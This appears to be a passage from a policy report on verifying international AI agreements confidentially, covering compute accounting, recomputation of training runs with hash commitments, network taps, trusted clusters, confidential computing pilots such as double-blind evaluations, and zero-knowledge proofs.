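| The developer used the declared data and procedure | Whether the run matches the declaration, and whether it broke a named rule |
| The model passed the required tests | Pass or fail, and confirmation that the tests ran on the declared model |
| The deployed model is the one that passed | Same or different |
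| There were no undeclared runs | Whether declared uses account for all the relevant chips, within an agreed margin, and whether there are signs of hidden ones |

A computing limit can apply to the total number of operations or to the number per second, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. Inspectors could largely check a limit on speed by counting chips of known types. For a limit on the total, they would also need to know how long and how hard the chips worked:

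*operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time*

For example, 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations if they run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. If the limit were 10^26, the inspectors would need to learn only that the total was below it. The percentage of top speed achieved is a commercial secret because it shows how efficiently the developer uses its chips.

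Checks on data and procedure come closest to exposing the developer's methods. If a rule bans a certain type of biological data, inspectors need to know whether the developer used any, but they don't need to see the rest of the data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate for checking whether a particular item was used, but so far it covers only models whose developers disclose their weights or training data. For code, Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reads everything and reports only findings relevant to compliance. Inspectors would have to make sure that the reviewer saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Its findings could also leak information, since a rival could learn from a report of a new training algorithm that there was something worth stealing.

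Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass without making it safer. But a developer that cannot see the questions has to worry that they will extract information unrelated to safety. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to very little information, such as a pass or fail, and preventing the test program from reading individual weights. The score can usually stay hidden, but failing a test of weapons knowledge would still reveal that the model has a dangerous capability.

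Passing an inspection means little if the developer then offers customers a different model. Inspectors need to check that the deployed model is the one they tested, but they can do this without learning how either works. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to detect a server running a substantially different model, though it might miss one that has been only slightly altered.

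Proving that there were no undeclared runs is much harder. A developer can produce evidence to prove that it carried out a particular run, but no single record proves that there were no others. Inspectors would have to account for the use of every large group of chips at known sites and look for secret sites. Monitoring data traffic helps only with the known sites, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) expressly excludes undeclared computing resources from its method.

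### Counting chips instead of uranium

Chips are the easiest of the main AI inputs to track as inspectors track nuclear material. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that computing hardware is physical, detectable and measurable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so governments could start by counting that company's chips.

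Inspectors could then draw up a balance like the one for a nuclear plant:

*unaccounted computing = capacity of the chips − declared use − confirmed idle time*

As with uranium, the same percentage error matters more at a larger site. At a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error is 1,000 chips. That might be tolerable under a rule about the largest models, since Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. But 1,000 chips is more than 100 times the computing capacity used for about half of the innovations Scher discusses. A ban on research into new methods would therefore need other evidence, such as interviews or reports from whistle-blowers.

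The comparison with uranium also has limits, because chips are not used up and the same chip can train a forbidden model one day and serve customers the next. Inspectors can tell from the chips what a site could do, as they can from the reactors and pipes at a chemical plant, but they need evidence about the computation to learn what the site actually did.

Theft is also harder to detect, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, whereas removing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kilograms short. An inspector can return a chemical sample or leave it at the plant, but a promise to delete a file is much less convincing because nobody can readily prove that no other copy exists.

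Harack and colleagues think a visitor to a data centre would be very unlikely to discover highly sensitive information by looking around, whereas an inspector in a centrifuge hall or a chemical plant can learn it from the equipment. The visitor would see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are largely what inspectors come to check, but the developer's main secrets are in electronic form. Physical visits could therefore be fairly open, which would make AI inspectors' job easier in this respect. However, the world already has millions of AI chips, too many for inspectors to keep examining in detail.

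AI methods may also lose their value faster than industrial ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched OpenAI's o1 with its R1 model within a few months, despite having little information about how o1 worked. By contrast, the centrifuge designs that Khan took in the 1970s were useful to Pakistan for years.

Delay could therefore protect some AI secrets. A developer could submit a commitment to its records immediately, so that it could not alter them unnoticed, and open them to inspectors months later. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin with long delays and gradually shorten them. But inspectors would also discover violations later, perhaps after a developer had already used a forbidden model. Delay also does little for weights that contain dangerous capabilities, because a model that could help somebody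 make a weapon would remain dangerous after better models had made it commercially obsolete.

### What totals and traffic reveal

Inspectors may think a total is harmless because it contains no code or weights. But engineers often estimate the operations in a training run with a simple rule:

*operations ≈ 6 × weights used at each step × fragments of text*

Suppose an inspector reports that a training run took 6 × 10^25 operations. If a rival guesses that the developer used 20 trillion fragments of text, it can estimate that the model uses about 500 billion weights at each step. The rival then knows roughly how large a model the developer considered worth building. If the inspector reported only that the run took fewer than 10^26 operations, the rival would learn much less.

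Patterns over time can be just as useful to a rival. Chips in a training run exchange updates regularly, so the timing of their traffic could help a rival work out how the developer divided the task among them. A change from steady training to irregular customer requests could show that a new model was about to go on sale. Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that AI makes this worse, because better analysis of monitoring data helps inspectors infer things the developer never meant to disclose as well as find violations.

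How sensitive a declaration is depends on what it covers. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how they are used, which can include model weights and algorithms. Ownership records could still give an enemy a list of targets, and the UN board warns that even locations and computing capacity may reveal strategic information. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

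Some of these worries may be exaggerated. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry's general technical figures, so publishing them would be unlikely to change who is ahead. This argument is good when applied to industry-wide figures but weaker for one company's unreleased model. An information barrier could reduce the risk by showing inspectors only whether a figure is within its limit.

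### Is confidential verification feasible?

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI without exposing secrets. They outline six largely separate layers of checks, using features built into chips, devices attached to them and information from people. But they expect states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistle-blower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although a state might defeat them by choosing loyal staff.

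Harack and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, also in July 2025. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but might be able to within a few years with a serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and AI use by armies and intelligence agencies. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

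The UN board found no consensus on hardware that could verify claims between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected it to reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Evidence from working systems is still limited. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot the company was building on a single rack of chips. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

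In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue from nuclear history that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology. They also criticise AI researchers for mixing IAEA safeguards with arms control, in which rival states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. The choice between the two affects who might learn a developer's secrets. An international inspectorate can let a state reject individual inspectors, but under a treaty between two rivals, the inspectors may come from the government the developer fears most.

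Daley's example from 1963 supports their point. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Better instruments might have narrowed the gap, but the governments would still have had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

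These positions are compatible, since Harack and colleagues also say that nothing will happen without political will. There has been some political interest. According to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In China, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

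In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. They examine how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into specific claims that each could check, and discuss human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring as complementary approaches. They write that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

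The United States and China have started with something less intrusive than inspections. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks continued despite accusations of AI theft. Because each government could report its own incidents under such a system, neither would have to let the other's inspectors near its models.

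## Checking training runs by recomputation and network monitoring

Inspectors could check how a developer trained a model by having a trusted cluster, a small group of computers secured so that both sides trust what it runs and what it releases, repeat small parts of the work. The developer commits to its records in advance so that it cannot change them later, and the cluster reports only whether the repeated steps give the recorded results. This can show that a declared training run happened as described, but not that the developer did nothing else, so inspectors would also need evidence from the data centre's network cables or power supply.

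### From commitment to verdict

The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the other numbers the program needs to continue from that point. It also records the code, the settings and the data used in each step.
2. It computes a commitment to these records and sends that to the inspectors. The records themselves stay with the developer.
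3. The inspectors choose segments of the run at random.
4. The developer loads the records for those segments into the trusted cluster. The cluster checks them against the commitment, starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The cluster releases a pass or a fail.

The segments must be chosen at random after the developer's commitment, because a developer who knew the choice beforehand would need honest records only for those segments. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking published research, therefore chooses them using a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as one taken from the next entry in a public blockchain.

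The cluster should also report a single result for the whole batch. Separate results for 300 segments would release up to 300 yes-or-no answers, and far fewer answers could reveal a training setting.

### Fixing a million records with one fingerprint

Developers would make the commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

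A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into a single hash, called the root. Suppose a run has four records and, for simplicity, each hash has only two characters:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 4 | 7c, e1, 39, a4 |
| Pairs | 52 (from 7c and e1), d8 (from 39 and a4) |
| Root | 0f (from 52 and d8) |

The developer sends the inspectors only the root, 0f. If the inspectors later choose record 3, the developer loads that record into the cluster along with the hashes a4 and 52. The cluster hashes the record to get 39, combines 39 with a4 to get d8, and combines 52 with d8 to get 0f. If the developer had altered the record, the calculation would end in a different root. Records 1, 2 and 4 never have to leave the developer's storage. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to load, so checking one record from a run with a million records requires loading about 20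 hashes.

A hash can still reveal a record that is easy to guess. If a record contained one training setting with a thousand plausible values, a rival could hash all thousand and see which hash matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

Storage is a bigger practical problem. If a model's weights take up a terabyte, a thousand checkpoints need at least 1,000 terabytes. In *SciCheck*, the researcher commits to the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data, keeps the segments drawn for checking and deletes the rest. This saves space and leaves less to steal, but inspectors who later become suspicious cannot go back to the deleted segments.

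### From proof-of-learning to prototypes

The method grew out of proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted it for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. Under that proposal, software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of the training that led to each snapshot. Because the snapshots come from the chips, they could also expose a run that the developer had not declared.

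The proposal depended on security features that many chips already in use lacked. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered repeating declared work in a data centre that every party trusted, but thought such a facility would be hard to achieve.

By 2026 researchers had working software for parts of the procedure. *Training Witnesses* reports tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system records a compressed fingerprint of the weights after every update and repeats about 1 percent of the updates. With the largest model, split across two chips, this added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. The system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap training data on a scale that could meaningfully corrupt a model.

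Those are modest costs, but leading developers train far larger models on thousands of chips. The system also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the system's intended use, but a treaty could not rely on the same assumption about a government.

In *OVIG* (2026), a customer hires a company to train a model and pays only if every sampled part of the run passes a check by recomputation. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the procedure, and a committee repeats the samples, so nobody has to hide the training method from the committee. Similarly, in *SciCheck*, another scientist repeats the work. Both systems usefully test whether recomputation can catch a false record, but they provide little evidence about whether two rivals could use it without exposing secrets.

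### How many steps to repeat

If a share *p* of the steps is false and the cluster checks *n* of them, then:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

This is the same reasoning as for choosing buildings in a challenge inspection. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, applies it to AI. The formula gives these results:

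| Steps checked | 1% of steps false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false steps and hardly at all on the length of the run, so a small cluster can check a large one. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days to run 100,000 training steps, at about 78 seconds per step. Repeating 300 of those steps would take all 10,000 chips about six and a half hours. A trusted cluster with 100 of the same chips would need about 27 days, if it could hold the model and ran as efficiently.

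In that run, 1 percent is 1,000 steps. Three hundred checks would therefore be a good test of whether the developer had followed the declared procedure throughout, or had done the amount of computing it claimed, but a poor test of a ban on certain data, which might appear in only ten steps. The cluster would have to repeat about 26,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the run, to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of those ten. Searching all the committed data for the banned material would make more sense for a rule like this, and should take much less computing than repeating the training. Recomputation would then help confirm that the developer had used the committed data.

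The formula also assumes that the cluster always detects a false step and never flags an honest one. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest steps, a batch of 300 would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An inspectorate that checked many runs would soon accuse honest developers, so the comparison has to be extremely reliable.

### When honest results differ

Repeating a computation can give a different answer even if nobody cheats, because chips round results to a limited number of digits and the order of additions can affect the rounding. In one common format, for example, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) gives 0. The format cannot represent −65,503, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 before the final addition.

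Chips also add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, while its L40S chip returns 0. A training run contains an enormous number of such calculations, and each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can build up.

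One solution is to accept results that are close enough. *SciCheck* keeps differences from building up by restarting each segment from a committed checkpoint. It then compares the error with the amount of training in the segment:

*relative error = distance between repeated and recorded weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment*

If the weights moved 10 units and the repeated segment ended 0.01 units from the recorded result, the relative error would be 0.1 percent. *OVIG* likewise sets its limit from measured differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) requires the stored data to match their hashes exactly but allows a small tolerance in the recomputed numbers.

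A tolerance is easy to introduce because developers do not have to change how they train. But a tight tolerance will fail some honest runs, and a loose one will allow changes that inspectors cannot detect. Requiring an exact match would be safer against a government that wanted to cheat.

Exact matching may be more practical than it appears. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified software for using models on several kinds of Nvidia chip. The results were identical bit for bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work among chips stayed the same. Only the number of requests processed together changed from moment to moment, and the operator could record that as a single number. The exception was a routine, used for some compressed models, whose results varied unpredictably because it added numbers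 in whatever order they arrived.

The trusted cluster would not need the same chips. Cankaya's program, which runs on ordinary processors, predicted every bit of a small language model's results on four types of Nvidia chip. Badash and colleagues also reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, without error. Neither study repeated a full training run, and Cankaya has not yet optimised the program for speed.

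Developers could instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya cites earlier work in which this cut the chips' output by about 20 percent, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its V4 models. If that holds for other developers, the slowdown would no longer be a strong reason to accept approximate matches.

Exact matching requires the developer to supply more secrets. The cluster needs the software versions, any custom code and details of how the developer divided the model among its chips, all of which help determine how cheaply the developer can train. The developer would have to load this information into the cluster with the weights, and the inspectors should not see it.

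### Work that nobody declared

A commitment covers only what the developer chose to record, so it can miss a whole batch of undeclared work, just as uranium accounts can. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that data centres keep a register of what each chip did and when. Inspectors would verify a sample of the entries, then calculate whether the remaining chip-hours could support a forbidden run. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could not account for 1 percent of them, those 216,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations at typical efficiency. That is far below a limit of 10^25, but about 32 data centres with the same gap would together reach it. As developers get better at training one model across many sites, inspectors will have to add up the gaps instead of judging each site alone.

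Other methods limit what the unexplained chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This protects secrets unusually well because inspectors would need to examine the cables and monitor the site but would not need to see any code. However, it suits data centres that only serve customers, because a site that is allowed to train models needs fast connections between groups.

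A memory test can show that a machine has no room for hidden work. Inspectors fill the memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces, which the machine can return quickly only if it still holds the data. In the MIRI paper, Cankaya estimates that filling a group of servers' working memory would take tens of minutes and filling their storage drives would take hours. Since the machines cannot do normal work during this time, inspectors could run the test only occasionally.

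### Watching the cables and the power supply

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. That copy would reveal the developer's secrets to inspectors, so current designs make the tap hash the data and send out only the hashes, while the developer keeps the original data. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and ask the developer to load the matching data into the trusted cluster, which checks whether the declared work accounts for that data.

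The location of the tap determines what it can reveal, both to the cluster and to a thief if the device leaks:

| Device | What it measures | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tap at the edge of the data centre | Customers' requests, the model's answers, operators' commands | Customer information, some research plans |
| Tap on storage cables | Training data and checkpoints | The data and the complete weights |
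| Tap between chips | Intermediate results and updates to the weights | How the developer trains and divides up the model |
| Power sensor | Electricity use over time | When training happens and how efficiently it runs |

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data centre costs. Taps inside it would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably have to record random samples, because the chips exchange so much data. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, but theirs doesn't have to withstand a government trying to defeat it.

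Taps at the edge are also safer for the developer because they expose fewer technical secrets. They cannot directly detect a secret training run inside the building, but they can make it hard to take the resulting model out, even if some hidden communication gets through. The MIRI paper suggests that inspectors could realistically keep such communication below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to send. A short description of a new training method could be sent in seconds, so the taps would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on research.

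Baker and colleagues propose using power sensors to estimate how much computing a site has done, and comparing that estimate with the total the site declared. If the declared work should have used 9 megawatts but the site used 10, inspectors would have to ask about the difference, which could come from cooling or inefficient code as well as from undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore list better estimates of the power a task should need as an unsolved problem.

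Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could show whether chips were training a model if a government was trying to disguise the training. Temporary access to the developer's code would help inspectors interpret the readings but would expose more secrets. The readings may also reveal more than they seem to. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI system used power, temperature and other chip measurements to judge whether the chips were training a model and how large it was. A sensor could protect this information by reporting only whether the total was within an agreed margin.

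Both sides have to trust these devices, which creates the same two problems as the instruments for checking warheads. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes using separate processors for each side. A simple glass splitter gives the developer a copy of every signal the tap sends to the inspectors. The developer computes the same hashes from its own data to check whether the signal contains anything else. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use them to hide a message.

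This greatly reduces how much of the electronics both sides have to trust, but someone must still make sure that every cable passes through the tap. The paper assumes that guards or cameras watch the building. The tap's designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have published only the design.

### Where to put the trusted cluster

Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build and guard a neutral data centre together. The developer sends in its records and the inspectors send in their tests, which they may also want to keep secret. The data centre checks the records against earlier commitments, runs the tests and releases the results without showing either side what the other supplied.

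The commitments could come from security features in the AI chips or from devices on the network. Harack and colleagues think that network devices might be ready after several months of concentrated work, whereas new chip features would take years to design and install. They also suggest using both, so that a weakness in one would not defeat the whole system. But they list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre among the research still to be done.

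The MIRI design would keep the cluster inside the developer's data centre. A guarded room, possibly with only three racks of equipment, would hold separate computers trusted by the developer, the inspectors and a third party. The computers would come from different suppliers and connect to the outside only through a few controlled cables. All three would receive the same records, repeat the same work and release a result only if they agreed.

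Cankaya prefers three computers to one shared machine because decades of work on warhead inspection have not produced complex electronics that rival governments both trust. Each government would need to trust only its own computer and the simple optical parts between the computers. A government's computer could send the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips without giving them the recorded result, so a compromised chip could not simply return it.

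Because a computer chosen by its rival would process its weights, the developer would use its own equipment to receive and resend every outgoing message, removing anything hidden in the signal or its timing. The inspectors would get back a copy of the message to confirm that it had not changed. A computer could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing and blocking a result, so the two sides would agree on how many such failures to tolerate before they investigated.

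The choice between these locations resembles the choice between sending a chemical plant's flow diagram to The Hague and leaving it at the plant. A neutral data centre would give the parties only one site to guard, but it would hold many developers' secrets and so attract spies. The MIRI design avoids moving the data, even in encrypted form, but it would need a secure room in every data centre, and a failure in any of them could expose a developer's secrets. The inspectors' equipment would also be on the territory of the government they were checking, which could shut them out if it left the agreement. Rivals making a first agreement would probably find it easier to accept leaving the data in place.

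### Problems still to solve

The MIRI design is a working draft that Cankaya published partly so that specialists could find its mistakes. Its detailed example traces a customer's request to a model that has already been trained. Training is harder to monitor because many more chips work together, so inspectors would have to treat a whole cluster as one unit or install the more expensive internal taps. Cankaya's study of taps recommends starting with a pilot that covers only the use of trained models. That would be a sensible test of the equipment, but it would not solve the problem of monitoring training.

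Baker and colleagues also want better ways to detect code and data designed to mislead a check that repeats only part of a run. They call for more work on tamper-proof enclosures, and for specialists to attack prototypes before governments rely on them. The trusted cluster needs the most demanding tests because a leak of a few bits from it could matter, whereas the main data centre could tolerate a much larger leak.

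Governments would also need to agree on what happens after a failed check. A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software, and Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating it to future negotiations. Exact recomputation would help because a random fault should disappear when the cluster repeats the step, while a false record should fail again. To find out why the record was false, inspectors would have to ask for more than a pass-or-fail result, and the developer would have to decide how much of its method to reveal to clear itself.

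## Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

A trusted cluster works only if both sides trust its computers, but two technologies could reduce how much trust this requires. Confidential computing uses built-in features of commercial chips to isolate data while a program is using it and to certify which program is running. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The developer produces a file showing that it ran a computation correctly, and others can check the file without seeing the data. Companies already sell confidential computing, and evaluators have used it to test a commercial AI model. Zero-knowledge proofs are much slower, but they are improving quickly.

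### A test that neither side can read

An evaluator may want to test a model with secret questions about weapons, while the developer will not hand over the model's weights. If the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them and may train on them, perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

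Confidential computing lets the two sides bring their secrets to a machine that neither can look into:

1. The machine starts an isolated environment. The chip creates a temporary encryption key and encrypts everything the environment keeps in memory. The machine's owner can switch the environment off but cannot read what is in it.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
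3. The chip issues a certificate listing the measurements. It signs the certificate with a key that comes from secrets the manufacturer put into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.
4. The evaluator and the developer each check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the software they agreed on. They also check that the certificate includes a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
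5. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the measured software can open them.
6. The software runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Engineers call the third and fourth steps attestation. A measurement shows only that the software has not changed, so both sides also need to know what the software does. They can learn this by reading the source code if it is public and everyone who compiles it gets the same measurement.

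But the developer's code for running its model may contain algorithmic secrets. Trask and colleagues propose breaking such code into operations too basic to be secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. The developer can then black out parts of its code, and a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring code the same way.

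Isolation slows AI models only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7 percent for running a model with 8 billion weights, and almost none for one with 70 billion. Large models need several AI chips that exchange data. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

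### Pilots from GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial between two organisations used no secret material. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

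*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes using a security chip found in most servers to produce a signed record that ties a model's final weights to the code and data that produced them. The system handled only fine-tuning with public data, and no outsider had audited it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses trusted hardware for safety tests and acknowledges that the method still depends on the companies that supply the hardware.

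In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe it as the first of its kind for a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, drew its questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers.

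The test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues do not give the model's size, but the choice of chip suggests an upper limit. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model could have had at most 40 billion weights if all of them had to fit there at two bytes each. The researchers also give no price for the test, and they cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 percent for the slowdown instead of measuring it. They think the main obstacle is now the staff time needed for legal agreements and code review.

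The pilot fell short of the full method. Rewriting the model to use only open operations would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the certificate. These gaps posed little risk to Google's weights, because Google ran the cloud. They mattered more for the evaluators, who had to trust Google not to exploit them to read the questions. Relying on that trust is probably acceptable when a company has invited the evaluators and wants a credible result. NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software in research on AI evaluation.

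### When the inspected party owns the machine

Cloud companies offer confidential computing to customers who rent machines but do not fully trust the company's staff. Trask and colleagues say its guarantees hold as long as the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer do not collude against the user. Under a treaty, the operator might be the government that inspectors suspect of cheating. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

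University researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could undermine the certificates, including those for Nvidia's AI chips, according to SC Media. The chipmakers AMD and Intel responded that their protections do not cover physical attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the certificate alone if the inspected party has unsupervised access to the machine, although excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked cages.

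Software mistakes are easier to fix. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a confidential-computing system that Meta had built for AI features in WhatsApp. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. Several arose because the measurement left something out or the software did not check the certificate fully. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly; the remaining eight were minor. The auditors concluded that the approach can work, but only if engineers get hundreds of details right.

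Trusting the chip's manufacturer is a harder problem. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who controls the manufacturer's certifying keys could in principle issue a valid certificate for software that never ran. If a Chinese company made the chips used in a Chinese data centre, American inspectors would have to consider whether Beijing could obtain the keys. If an American company made them, the Chinese developer would worry that the chips might leak its secrets.

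Chinese officials have already raised this kind of worry. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20 chip, including alleged location tracking and remote shutdown, according to Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. A developer that trains models on a rival country's chips has already accepted some of this risk, but an inspection adds a channel to the other side that a hidden function in the chip could use to send secrets out.

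Gloria Z advocates chip designs that anyone can inspect. Several projects have published designs for security components, and some commercial products use them, but outsiders still cannot see much of how factories make the chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, for which he suggests a neutral data centre. Cankaya relies on guarded rooms and inspected wiring, so that nobody has to examine the inside of a chip. Confidential computing could still help inside a guarded room or a neutral data centre, because an attacker would have to get past the guards as well as the chip's protections.

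### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

To prove how its model produced an answer, a developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. The proof then shows that those weights produce that answer to a particular question. For a training step, it shows that the committed weights, data and procedure lead to the next committed set of weights. As in the warhead test, the person checking learns whether the claim is true without learning the secret behind it.

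Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A × B = C*, where:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| *C* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks a random list of numbers *r*, such as (1, 2), and works out both sides:

*A × (B × r) = A × (17, 23) = (63, 143)*

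*C × r = (63, 143)*

If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the second line would end in 145. A false result could pass by luck, but the chance is tiny if the checker picks *r* from a large enough range. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps and this check about 300 million. A zero-knowledge system performs checks like this on committed numbers and masks the results so that they reveal nothing.

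Producing the proof takes the most computing power, because the developer has to express the computation as a huge set of equations. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reviewed earlier systems, including ZKML, zkLLM and VeriLoRA, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Two newer systems are *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) and *Sable* (November 2026).

| System | What it proves | Largest model in the reported results | Time to produce the proof |
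|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | One use of a model | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | One use of a model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One step of a limited form of fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
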